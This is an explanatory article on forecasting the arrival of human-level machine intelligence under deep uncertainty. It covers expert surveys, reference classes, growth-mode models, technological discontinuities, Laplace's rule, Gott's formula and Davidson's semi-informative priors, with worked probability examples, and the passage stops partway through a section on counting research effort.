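# Forecasting the future of machine intelligence from samples and statistics under deep uncertainty

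## What is being forecast and what makes the uncertainty deep

Forecasting machine intelligence means estimating when computer systems will reach a stated level of ability, how likely that is by a given year, and what may follow. Governments, companies and research funders use these estimates to decide what to prepare for and how soon. Much of the work tries to estimate when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people.

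There are no direct data on when such machines will arrive. An insurer can estimate the chance that a house burns down by counting houses and fires, but such machines have never arrived, and if they do, it will presumably happen only once. There is also no measure of how far off they are. Chess had such a measure. In a 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly expected a program to overtake the best human player in 1997. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) describes that forecast and notes that no comparable metric exists for machine intelligence in general. Researchers have built many tests of AI systems since then, but the best systems often reach the top of the scale on the leading tests within two years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting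 and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND.

### The target and its stages

The most widely used definitions come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives them in full. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists once machines, without human help, can do every task better than human workers and at lower cost. The second milestone, full automation of labor (FAOL), arrives once people could build machines that do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply than the people now employed in it. Both definitions exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and for both, the researchers told respondents to think of "feasibility,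 not adoption".

Respondents in 2023 put FAOL about 70 years later than HLMI, although the two sound nearly equivalent because an occupation looks like a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know the reason for the gap. Some respondents may have taken FAOL to require that employers adopt the machines, contrary to its wording. Sarma and colleagues make the same mistake when they describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment. Other forecasts have different targets. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), as Sarma and colleagues use the term, means systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level, which is a lower bar than performing every task. Transformative AI means AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

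A forecast date also depends on which stage the forecaster means. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. A capability exists once a single system has it, probably inside the company that developed it. Deployment comes when widely used products and workflows include the capability. Societal transformation begins when the effects become measurable in productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics. Long gaps can separate these stages. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity. That delay may not apply to AI, because software spreads faster (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months) and a sufficiently capable system might help with its own deployment.

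A computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who forecasts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right, and one person can hold both views. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that economists, on average, gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. Even "moderate" progress meant automating almost all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person five days. The median economist still expected the US economy to grow by only 2.5% a year, compared with official and private forecasts of around 2%.

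Forecasters still disagree after definitions are cleared up. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about long-run economic outcomes came mostly from different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less from different beliefs about how fast AI would improve. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing.

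### From risk to deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. People can work out the odds of a fair die by reasoning alone, but they have to count fires to estimate the odds of one. A business can plan in either case. A champagne producer, for example, knows roughly what share of the bottles will burst and treats the loss as a fixed cost. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory cannot estimate the odds in either way, because too few other situations resemble this one.

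Knight did not think the line between risk and uncertainty was sharp. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, he conceded that nothing is absolutely unique, so a person can always form a class of similar cases by defining similarity more loosely. For example, someone considering a factory extension could count how many factory extensions of any kind have paid off. Another method is to look at how often the person making the judgement has been right before, whatever the situation. AI forecasters use both methods and call them reference classes and track records.

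Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, explained the same idea with examples. Roulette is not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy is only slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately so. He saw no scientific basis for calculating the probability of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years or the obsolescence of a new invention: "We simply do not know." He added that people who have to act anyway behave as if they had done the calculation. The arrival of HLMI belongs among his most uncertain cases, but researchers still dispute whether this means nobody should give it a probability.

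Knight and Keynes were mainly concerned with missing odds. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND study of long-term policy, widened the difficulty. They define deep uncertainty as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

- the model that describes how the main driving forces relate to one another
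- the probability distributions for the key variables in that model
- how to value the possible outcomes

The clearest dispute over how to model AI progress is whether systems that do AI research will speed up their own improvement. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers. Those at the leading companies regularly discussed this feedback loop with colleagues, while the academics were consistently sceptical. Models with and without the loop could fit today's measurements equally well and still give dates many years apart.

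People who accept the same model may disagree about its probabilities. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau for lack of data or energy, continue at recent rates, or accelerate dramatically. A planner would have to assign probabilities to these outcomes, and the evidence does not determine what they should be.

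The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, though some of this disagreement may reflect different expectations rather than different values. Sarma and colleagues give a clearer example of conflicting values, in which a government official and a venture capitalist accept the same forecast but make different choices because they weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently.

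Forecasters cannot remove this uncertainty by the usual method of repeatedly comparing models' predictions with outcomes and discarding the models that fail. That method works for systems with a short cycle, but Lempert and colleagues point out that nobody can use it on a model of the distant future. A good fit to historical data helps only if we assume that the future will bring no surprises, which is in doubt here.

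### Probabilities, scores and errors

Most forecasters still state probabilities, and a few concepts are enough to understand them. A probability distribution divides 100% among all the possible outcomes. Here is an invented forecaster's distribution for the arrival of HLMI.

| Arrival of HLMI | Probability | Cumulative probability |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2030 | 10% | 10% |
| 2031–2040 | 30% | 40% |
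| 2041–2050 | 20% | 60% |
| 2051–2100 | 25% | 85% |
| Later or never | 15% | 100% |

Plotting the right-hand column against the years gives the cumulative curve. A percentile is the year in which that curve reaches a given height, and the 50th percentile is the median. If the forecaster spreads the probability evenly within each period, the 25th percentile falls at the end of 2035, the median at the end of 2045 and the 75th percentile at the end of 2080. The distribution has no average date because it assigns some probability to "never", which is one reason forecasters quote medians. Grace and colleagues report a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, which are two points on a single cumulative curve.

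Conditional probability is the chance of one thing given another:

P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

If HLMI has not arrived by the end of 2030, the invented forecaster's chance of arrival by 2040 falls from 40% to 0.30 / 0.90, or 33%, and the median slips to the middle of 2048, even though nothing has changed except the date. Published forecasts are often conditional too. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey by Karger and colleagues, economists expect growth of 3.5% a year in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, but they give rapid progress by 2030 only a 14% chance. Quoting the 3.5% without the condition misstates their forecast.

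Bayes' rule gives the change in the probability of a hypothesis H when evidence E comes in:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

The probability before the evidence, P(H), is the prior. Let H be the hypothesis that AI research is speeding itself up, with a prior of 20%, and let E be the event that AI systems master some hard new test within a year. If E has a 90% chance when H is true and a 30% chance when it is false, then P(E) is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.42, and observing E raises the probability of H to 0.18 / 0.42, about 43%. A second forecaster with the same prior, who thinks E had a 60% chance either way, stays at 20%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, so forecasters who disagree about the model can continue to disagree even as they share more evidence.

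Judging forecasters requires outcomes. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other percentages. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated but of little use. The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell wet days from dry ones. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect, and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25. If someone gives three events chances of 90%, 70% and 60%, and only the last does not happen, the score is (0.01 + 0.09 + 0.36) / 3, or about 0.15. Exaggerating confidence makes the expected score worse. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance expects a score of 0.21 if they say 70% and 0.30 if they say 100%.

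Both measures need many resolved questions, and Sarma and colleagues note that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts to calibrate against. Forecasters do have a record on other, mostly shorter-term questions, but relying on it for AGI requires an argument that their skill carries over.

The last distinction is between sampling error and bias. Sampling error comes from chance and shrinks as the sample grows. For a share near 50%, a random sample of 1,000 people typically misses by about 1.6 percentage points, and one of 250,000 by about 0.1. Bias comes from sampling people who don't represent the population, and a larger sample does not reduce it. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) compared online surveys with official counts of first COVID-19 vaccinations. A survey with about 250,000 responses a week was further off than one with about 75,000,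 and its tiny margin of error made the wrong answer look certain. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) found that, in India, a survey with a median of 25,000 responses was about as accurate as a random sample of two people, while a smaller, designed survey of about 2,700 was as accurate as a random sample of nine.

### Methods as ways of drawing a sample

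Gruetzemacher and colleagues divide forecasting techniques into statistical ones, such as extending a trend, and judgmental ones, such as surveys, and place scenario analysis outside both. For the purpose of deciding how far to trust them, it helps to see them all as ways of drawing a sample. Historians of technology draw past cases, survey teams draw opinions, and people who fit trends draw measurements. Modellers draw simulated runs, and scenario authors draw written futures. Of any such sample one can ask:

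- What population does it represent?
- How did somebody draw it?
- Are the draws independent of one another?

AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes how the 2023 expert survey sampled researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. Even a perfect sample would show only when these researchers expect HLMI, which may or may not be close to when it comes. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people, every author it could reach, without mentioning risk in the invitation, and 2,778 took part. People who had been undergraduates in Asia were only 84% as likely as average to respond, and they expected HLMI earlier, so their underrepresentation makes the published date slightly later than it would otherwise be.

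Independence is harder to get, because AI researchers read the same papers and watch the same product launches. If the errors of any two forecasters have correlation r, then n forecasters provide only as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With r at 0.2, a hundred forecasters provide about as much information as five independent ones, and adding more can't raise that number above five.

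Other methods have different weak points. With past technologies, the weak point is the population, because analysts decide which cases count by their own idea of what resembles AI, as Knight's remark about loose similarity suggests. With measured trends, it is often how the sample is drawn. Researchers tend to test tasks they can score easily, and these may not represent the rest of human work. A modeller can nearly eliminate sampling error by running a simulation ten thousand times with independent draws. But the runs represent the modeller's assumptions, and if the model has the wrong form, every run shares that fault, much as the vaccine survey's 250,000 responses shared theirs.

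Scenario authors usually write three or four stories and, as Lempert and colleagues describe the practice, choose them to differ from one another and to span the plausible range. The share of scenarios in which an event occurs is therefore not an estimate of its probability. For example, if HLMI arrives by 2035 in two out of four scenarios, that does not mean it has a 50% chance of arriving by then.

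## Past cases as evidence: choosing a reference class

Reference class forecasting means predicting how a case will turn out from the outcomes of similar past cases. Those past cases are the reference class, and the share of them in which an event happened is that event's base rate. The method comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued in 1979 that people forecast badly largely because they neglect how similar ventures turned out. Starting from the record of the class is called taking the outside view, as opposed to the inside view, which starts from the details of the case at hand.

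Kahneman's own example was a team he belonged to that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members guessed they would need 18 to 30 months. One of them asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done from the same stage. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and the others had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells the story and adds figures for transport projects. Adjusted for inflation, construction costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 44.7% for rail, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels and 20.4% for roads, with no improvement over 70 years. Poor data or crude models would produce errors that average about zero and shrink as methods improve. Flyvbjerg therefore blames optimism, along with promoters who deliberately understate costs to get their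 projects approved.

To make a reference class forecast, a planner first chooses a class that is broad enough to be statistically meaningful and narrow enough to be comparable. The planner then tabulates the outcomes in that class and judges where the present case falls among them. Because that judgement is probably biased too, the last step is to pull it back towards the class average:

forecast = class average + r × (own estimate − class average)

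*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2013) gives the example of a rail line that its planner expects to cost $4 billion, when comparable lines cost $7 billion on average. If the correlation between such estimates and actual outcomes has been 0.6 in the past, the forecast is 7 + 0.6 × (4 − 7), or $5.2 billion. A planner whose estimates have no record of accuracy should use the average for comparable lines.

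The British Department for Transport adopted a simpler version in 2004, in which promoters add a fixed percentage to their budget. Records of 172 completed roads showed that adding 15% gives an even chance of staying within budget and adding 32% gives an 80% chance. The first practical use was for a proposed tram line in Edinburgh, which its promoters expected to cost about £320 million, including a 25% allowance for surprises. Reviewers replaced that allowance with the percentages for rail, based on 46 comparable projects. Added to the promoters' base cost of £255 million, these gave budgets of £357 million for an even chance and £400 million for an 80% chance.

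Flyvbjerg concedes that an outside view can miss outcomes beyond all precedent, and that a reference class is harder to find for an unfamiliar technology. No fleet of fusion plants exists, for example, so cost analysts use other very large projects as their reference class, and *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) acknowledges doubts about whether the pattern of overruns applies to fusion. A fusion plant is at least a construction project, whereas HLMI has no such obvious class. Sarma and colleagues consider historical analogies of limited value for AGI because it is unprecedented. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and claim that no suitable class exists.

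### One event, many classes

Even ordinary cases belong to more than one class. The British guidance counts guided buses on wheels as roads and guided buses on tracks as rail. To have an even chance of staying within budget, the promoter of a guided bus line estimated at £100 million should set aside £115 million if it counts as a road and £140 million if it counts as rail. Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* points out that someone founding a company could consult the success rate of startups, of all new businesses, of startups founded by friends or of their own past ventures.

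An event can be classified in several ways, its probability can change with the classification, and nothing about the event determines which classification is right. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Suppose John Smith is a 50-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis. His chance of living to 61 is lower if we count only 50-year-old Englishmen with tuberculosis than if we count all 50-year-old Englishmen. Making the class as specific as possible does not help, because the only person who matches John Smith in every respect is John Smith himself, and we don't yet know whether he will live to 61.

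Critics usually raise the problem against frequentists, who define probability as a frequency within a class. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the rival accounts have versions of it as well:

- The classical account divides probability equally among the possible cases, so the answer depends on how somebody lists the cases.
- On the logical account, a probability is the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis, and it varies with the evidence included and the language used to describe it.
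- A propensity is the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome, and people can describe the set-up behind a single event in more or less detail.
- Subjectivists treat probability as a person's degree of belief. They escape the problem if they allow any consistent set of beliefs, but then they offer little guidance on what to believe. Once they require beliefs to match observed frequencies, they have to choose a class.

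Hájek concludes that conditional probabilities are the basic kind, so every probability is a probability given some description. This clarifies what a base rate means but not which description to use.

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that because different methods are calibrated on different sets of cases, people can choose a method that is calibrated on the set they care about. For example, a life insurer needs a mortality table that is right on average across its own customers. The paper concedes that such calibration is too much to hope for when somebody faces only a few high-stakes decisions.

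The reply works best where many outcomes are known. *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (2024) uses algorithms to choose classes of companies, balancing how similar the companies are against how many there are. Forecasters of sales or technology costs can check their choice of class against long records. Nobody can do this for HLMI, so the case for any class depends on how people built it.

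### Growth modes in the world economy

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson used the whole of economic history as a reference class. He fitted a combination of exponential curves to 54 estimates of world output going back to two million BC. Each curve represents one "growth mode" with a constant doubling time. He included the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode for comparison.

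| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Faster than the previous mode by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 145 times |

If a new growth mode were faster than industry by a factor similar to those of past transitions, the world economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The date of such a transition is much less certain. World output doubled 7.6 times because of farming and 8.9 times because of hunting. If industry had lasted for as many doublings, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996, respectively. Using the 16 doublings of brain size instead gives 2072, and another way of counting doublings gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. In the abstract of the December 2000 version, Hanson wrote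 only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

Hanson mentions computers that replace most human labour as a possible cause. But the growth figures do not identify a cause, so anyone who uses them to forecast HLMI has to add the link between the two.

The class contains only two transitions between economic modes, or three counting the change from brain growth to hunting, and all of them belong to a single history in which each mode grew out of the one before. For the time before 10,000 BC, Hanson had just two population estimates. He treated the whole period as one smooth mode partly because the genetic evidence could not rule out exponential growth. If growth came in bursts, the data do not show them. Hanson's later blog post *Testing My Growth Model* describes the data on the animal, forager and early farming eras as "pretty poor".

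Failed accelerations are also missing from the sample. A burst of growth that fades after a few centuries is never counted as a growth mode, and Hanson models swings lasting 500 to 1,500 years as error. Even the number of modes depends on the formula. When Hanson added the curves together, he needed an extra mode between farming and industry to fit the data, and the possible doubling time of the next mode ranged from 0.05 to 4 years.

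To test the model, Hanson fitted it only to data up to 1900. It then forecast that world output would grow 22-fold by 2000, but output grew 37-fold. Hanson's fitted values imply that output should have doubled in under 14 years from 2000, but Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, reports that it took until 2019. In another post, *The Great Cycle Rule*, Hanson defends using so few cases by arguing that ignoring the largest patterns in history would be crazy, even if nobody can be very sure of them.

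Roodman fitted a different curve to the same history. In his model there are no separate modes, and the growth rate rises with the size of the economy:

growth rate = s × (output)^B

The rest of the model consists of random shocks and a depreciation term. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, so each doubling of output raises this part of the growth rate by about 46%. A curve like this reaches infinity at a finite date, and Roodman's median date is 2047. Since output cannot be infinite, he takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than it looks. In an earlier curve of this type, published in 1960, the human population becomes infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

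Roodman contrasts his outside view with a reasonable inside view, in which slowing population growth and the end of catch-up growth in poorer countries reduce world economic growth to 2.5% a year or less. But an outside view can also point to a slowdown. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) compared models of productivity across countries and periods and found strong evidence that productivity rises by constant amounts, which means its percentage growth rate falls over time. Past growth can therefore support forecasts of an explosion, a sudden change of speed or a gradual slowdown, depending on the curve and period chosen.

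### Sudden jumps in technology

A class of separate technologies can include more cases, but it may not solve the problem of small numbers. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) collected cases in which a technology might have improved abruptly and measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a quantity stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, a reading of 800 today represents 100 years of progress in 5 years, or a jump of 95 years.

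Researchers examined 38 trends in about 21 areas. Twenty trends had at least one jump equal to more than ten years of progress, and 15 had at least one equal to more than a hundred. The researchers judged that in 12 trends (32%), a jump of more than a hundred years was also clearly outside the earlier trend. Nuclear weapons, for example, were a jump of about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per unit weight of explosive.

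The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, and Discover magazine reported that the project was offering between $50 and $500 for strong historical examples. The 32% is therefore a loose upper limit for similar technologies, as the researchers warn. Patchy historical records can also create false jumps. Two cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of their time, but perhaps only because so little is known about earlier machines. Other trends have data for only a short period, so real jumps may be missing.

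The 38 trends in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* are not independent cases, because one event can cause jumps in several trends. Columbus's second voyage, for example, produced a jump in the speed at which passengers, messages and military payloads could cross the Atlantic. Since anyone can define more trends of this kind, *Discontinuous progress in history* puts more weight on the number of events. Only ten events produced a clear jump equal to more than a hundred years of progress at the previous rate.

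Whether something counts as a jump also depends on the curve fitted to the earlier data. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one. Roodman's growth curve is also hyperbolic without its random shocks.

Applying the study to AI means choosing which subset of its trends to use. Among 16 trends in features of products, such as the size of ships, 69% had a jump of more than a hundred years. None of the six trends closer to measuring what a product is for, such as the amount of cotton a person could gin in a day, had one. A test score for an AI system could belong to either group. The unit also matters. On average, a trend had 0.001 large, clear jumps a year, or about a 1% chance per decade, which sounds far less alarming than 32%.

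The two AI trends in the study had no jump of even ten years. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in an image recognition contest that the neural network AlexNet won in 2012, although the researchers had only two earlier years for comparison. A forecaster who always predicts "no jump" will have an excellent record on trends like these until a jump happens. Sempere makes the same point about pandemics. If a pandemic has a 2% chance of occurring each year, people who say 0% will usually look better for decades than those who say 2%.

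### When classes conflict

One remedy is to take a weighted average of the classes. Suppose a forecaster is estimating the chance that some measure of AI ability will jump by more than a hundred years, and gives equal weight to the 69% for product features and the 0% for measures of purpose. The average is about 34%. If the forecaster splits product features into two classes with similar rates and weights all three equally, the average rises to about 46% without any new evidence. The forecaster could use past accuracy to choose better weights, but only if there were outcomes to score.

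The forecaster could instead report the whole range, from 0% to 69%, as a measure of ignorance. That avoids choosing weights, but the forecaster can still widen the range by including a far-fetched class or narrow it by leaving out an awkward one. Even a narrow range doesn't show that the answer is known. Hanson and Roodman both point to much faster growth this century, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they rely on the same economic history. The truth may also lie outside every class considered. Sempere suspects this is true of AI, where many observers failed to foresee the rise of large language models.

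A reference class can also serve more modestly as a starting point. Roodman does not assume that the outside view should prevail and values the friction between it and other views. The researcher Tom Davidson used reference classes to set a prior for AGI, which he then updated. It is difficult to decide how far to move from the starting point. In the rail example, the forecast is $6.4 billion if r is 0.2 and $4.3 billion if r is 0.9, so a planner who can choose r freely can justify almost any figure between the class average and the original guess. Flyvbjerg lets project managers use a smaller uplift only if they have evidence that they estimate costs much better than their colleagues did. Forecasters of HLMI have no resolved forecasts to offer as evidence, so they have to judge for themselves how much to trust their inside view.

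## Estimating a chance from failure so far

People have been trying to build machines with general intelligence since 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field of research. A forecaster can use their failure so far as evidence by treating each year as a failed trial. These failures don't imply that the next trial has no chance of success.

### Laplace's rule of succession

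The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, q, and that before the first trial all values of q between 0 and 1 are equally likely. This is a uniform prior. For a given q, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − q)^n, so by Bayes' rule n failures leave each value of q with a weight proportional to (1 − q)^n. The chance that the next trial succeeds is the average of q under those weights, with both integrals running from 0 to 1:

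∫ q(1 − q)^n dq / ∫ (1 − q)^n dq = [1 / ((n + 1)(n + 2))] / [1 / (n + 1)] = 1 / (n + 2)

If s of the n trials succeed, the same method gives a chance of (s + 1) / (n + 2) that the next trial will succeed. It is as if the forecaster had seen one success and one failure before the trials began.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied the rule to AGI, which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human at no greater cost. Each of the 64 years from 1957 to 2020 counts as a failure, so the rule gives a 1/66, or 1.5%, chance of success in 2021. The chance of failure in all 16 years from 2021 to 2036 is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which cancels to 65/81. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is therefore 16/81, or about 20%.

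With no failures to count, the rule gives a probability of 1/2. By this rule, the researchers at Dartmouth should have expected a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast. The 20% estimate for 2036 is too high for the same reason, because it starts from an absurdly high probability and only the 64 failures lower it.

The answer also depends on the length of a trial. The chance of AGI in the first ten years is 83% if a trial lasts two years, 91% if it lasts a year, 99% if it lasts a month and 99.97% if it lasts a day. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, illustrate the problem with an invented region that has had no earthquake for ten years. Its chance of an earthquake in the next ten is 33% if the whole decade is one trial and 48% if each year is a trial. As the trials get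 shorter, the figure approaches 50%. Sevilla and Erdil recommend using this limit. If nothing has happened in T years, the chance that nothing happens in the next t years is

1 / (1 + t/T)

A prior for the rate of events that is the same whether people measure time in days or years leads to similar formulas. The exponent of the expression is S + 1 if there have been S events in a fixed period, or S if the period begins with the first recorded event. From the three most recent earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more in Chile, this method gives a 62% chance of another before 2030, compared with 76% from Laplace's rule with monthly trials. From the last fourteen, going back to 1906, it gives 56%, compared with 60% from Laplace's rule with yearly trials. The choice of rule matters more when there are fewer events, and there have been none for AGI.

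For AGI by 2036, the new formula gives 1 − 64/80, again 20%, because the length of a trial hardly matters after 64 years of failure. But the formula is still too optimistic early on. After one year without success, it gives a 91% chance of success within the next ten years. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using it when the forecast covers a much longer period than the observations, or when there is good reason to expect a long wait.

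### Gott's random moment

Gott (1993), an astrophysicist at Princeton, arrived at the same formula without using trials. He first tried the idea at the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the wall was eight years old. He recalls telling a friend that it had a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later.

The argument assumes that nothing is special about the moment when someone observes a thing, so the moment is equally likely to fall anywhere in the thing's lifetime. It therefore has a 50% chance of falling in the middle half. A quarter of the lifetime has passed at the start of that half, so the future is three times as long as the past, and by the end the future is a third as long as the past. In general, something that has lasted T years has a chance of 1 / (1 + t/T) of lasting at least t more years. It has a 95% chance of lasting between T/39 and 39T more years.

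The search for AGI was 64 years old at the end of 2020, so this method gives a 95% chance that the search will last between 1.6 and about 2,500 more years. A range this wide is of little use to a planner, but it reflects how little information went into it.

In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, Gott (2007) tested the formula on the 313 heads of state and government who were in office on the day his 1993 paper appeared. Of the 312 cases already decided, 295 (94.55%) fell within the 95% range. But he would not use it at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guests have come specifically to see it begin and so are not observing it at a random moment. AGI forecasters may have a similar problem if people are asking when AGI will arrive because AI has just improved a great deal.

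Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argues that even observing something at a random moment is not enough to justify using Gott's formula. If someone picks a dog at random, there is a 50% chance that it is in the first half of its life. Once they learn that the dog is twelve, the chance depends on how long dogs live. Gott's formula would give a 60-year-old person an even chance of reaching 120. Caves chose six dogs over ten years old and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, that it would not live to twice its age at the time. Gott declined, and by 2008 all six dogs had died. Gott maintains that the formula applies to a random dog or to the whole sample, not to a group picked for being old. Caves agrees, but points out that Gott keeps using it to predict the future of particular things whose age he knows.

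Caves shows that the formula is correct for something of known age if the prior for its total duration T is proportional to 1/T², which favours no particular time scale. A forecaster can therefore still use it when they know nothing about how long such things last. Any relevant knowledge, for example that ambitious inventions tend to take decades, should go into the prior.

### Semi-informative priors

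Davidson did this for AGI. He wrote for the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956. Each year this person learns how much researchers have put into AI and whether AGI exists, but nothing about what AI systems can do. The person's forecast depends on four inputs:

- the first-trial probability, p, which is the chance of success on the first trial
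- the number of virtual successes, a, which controls how fast failures lower that chance
- the start date, from which the person counts failures
- the definition of a trial

Instead of a uniform prior, Davidson uses a beta distribution, which works as if the forecaster had already seen a successes and b failures. The chance of success on the first trial is then p = a / (a + b). Each real failure adds one to the total, so after n failures the chance of success on the next trial is

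a / (a + b + n) = 1 / (1/p + n/a)

Laplace's rule is the special case in which p is 1/2 and a is 1.

If p = 1/300, a = 1 and every year from 1957 to 2020 counts as a failure, there have been 64 failures, and the chance of success in 2021 is 1 / (300 + 64), or 1/364. The chance of failing in all 16 years from 2021 to 2036 is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379, which comes to 363/379. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is therefore 1 − 363/379, or about 4%. If p is 1/100 instead, that chance is 1 − 163/179, or about 9%.

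The same formula shows how much the failures matter. With a = 1, the table gives the chance of success within 16 years for someone just starting and for someone who has seen 64 years of failure.

| First-trial probability | At the start | After 64 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 20% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

Someone who expected AGI to take centuries learns little from 64 years without it. In this framework, a chance below about 5% comes mainly from a low p, rather than from the long history of failed attempts that people sometimes cite to argue that AGI must be far off.

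The value of a matters less. With p at 1/100, a hundred failures lower the chance of success on the next trial to 1/110 if a is 10, to 1/200 if a is 1 and to 1/1,100 if a is 0.1. Davidson finds the drop to 1/110 too small and the drop to 1/1,100 too large, and prefers values between 0.5 and 1. Using 0.5 instead of 1 in the main example lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.6%. Setting a to 1 also makes p easy to interpret, since a first-trial probability of 1/300 then means an even chance of success within 299 trials.

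### Choosing the first-trial probability

Most of the result therefore depends on p, and Davidson used four reference classes to choose it.

| Reference class | Suggested p per year | How informative he found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; conservative estimate 1/300, optimistic estimate 1/50 | Most |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
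| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter assumption | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For the ambitious technologies, he listed 11 achievements that took a median of 75 years. Because the list contains only successes, he adjusted for this in the conservative estimate, which corresponds to a 25% chance of AGI within a century of effort. The limit of 1/130 comes from assuming that history contains two transformations comparable to AGI. The limits from technologies under development in 2020 check the method, because applying a higher p to all of them would predict more breakthroughs per decade than anybody should expect. The conjectures have the best data, but proving a theorem may not be much like building AGI.

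Davidson settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100 for the first-trial probability, p, with a central value of 1/300. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. The reference class problem remains, since someone who picked other classes could get a different p. Epoch AI's explanation of the framework, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), mistakenly gives the first-trial probability as 4%, which is the resulting chance of AGI by 2036.

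### Counting researchers and computing power

Counting calendar years gives a year with ten researchers the same weight as a year with ten thousand. Davidson's alternative is to count each 1% increase in total researcher-years so far as one trial. He uses percentages because research tends to have diminishing returns and because nobody knows even the order of magnitude of the effort required.

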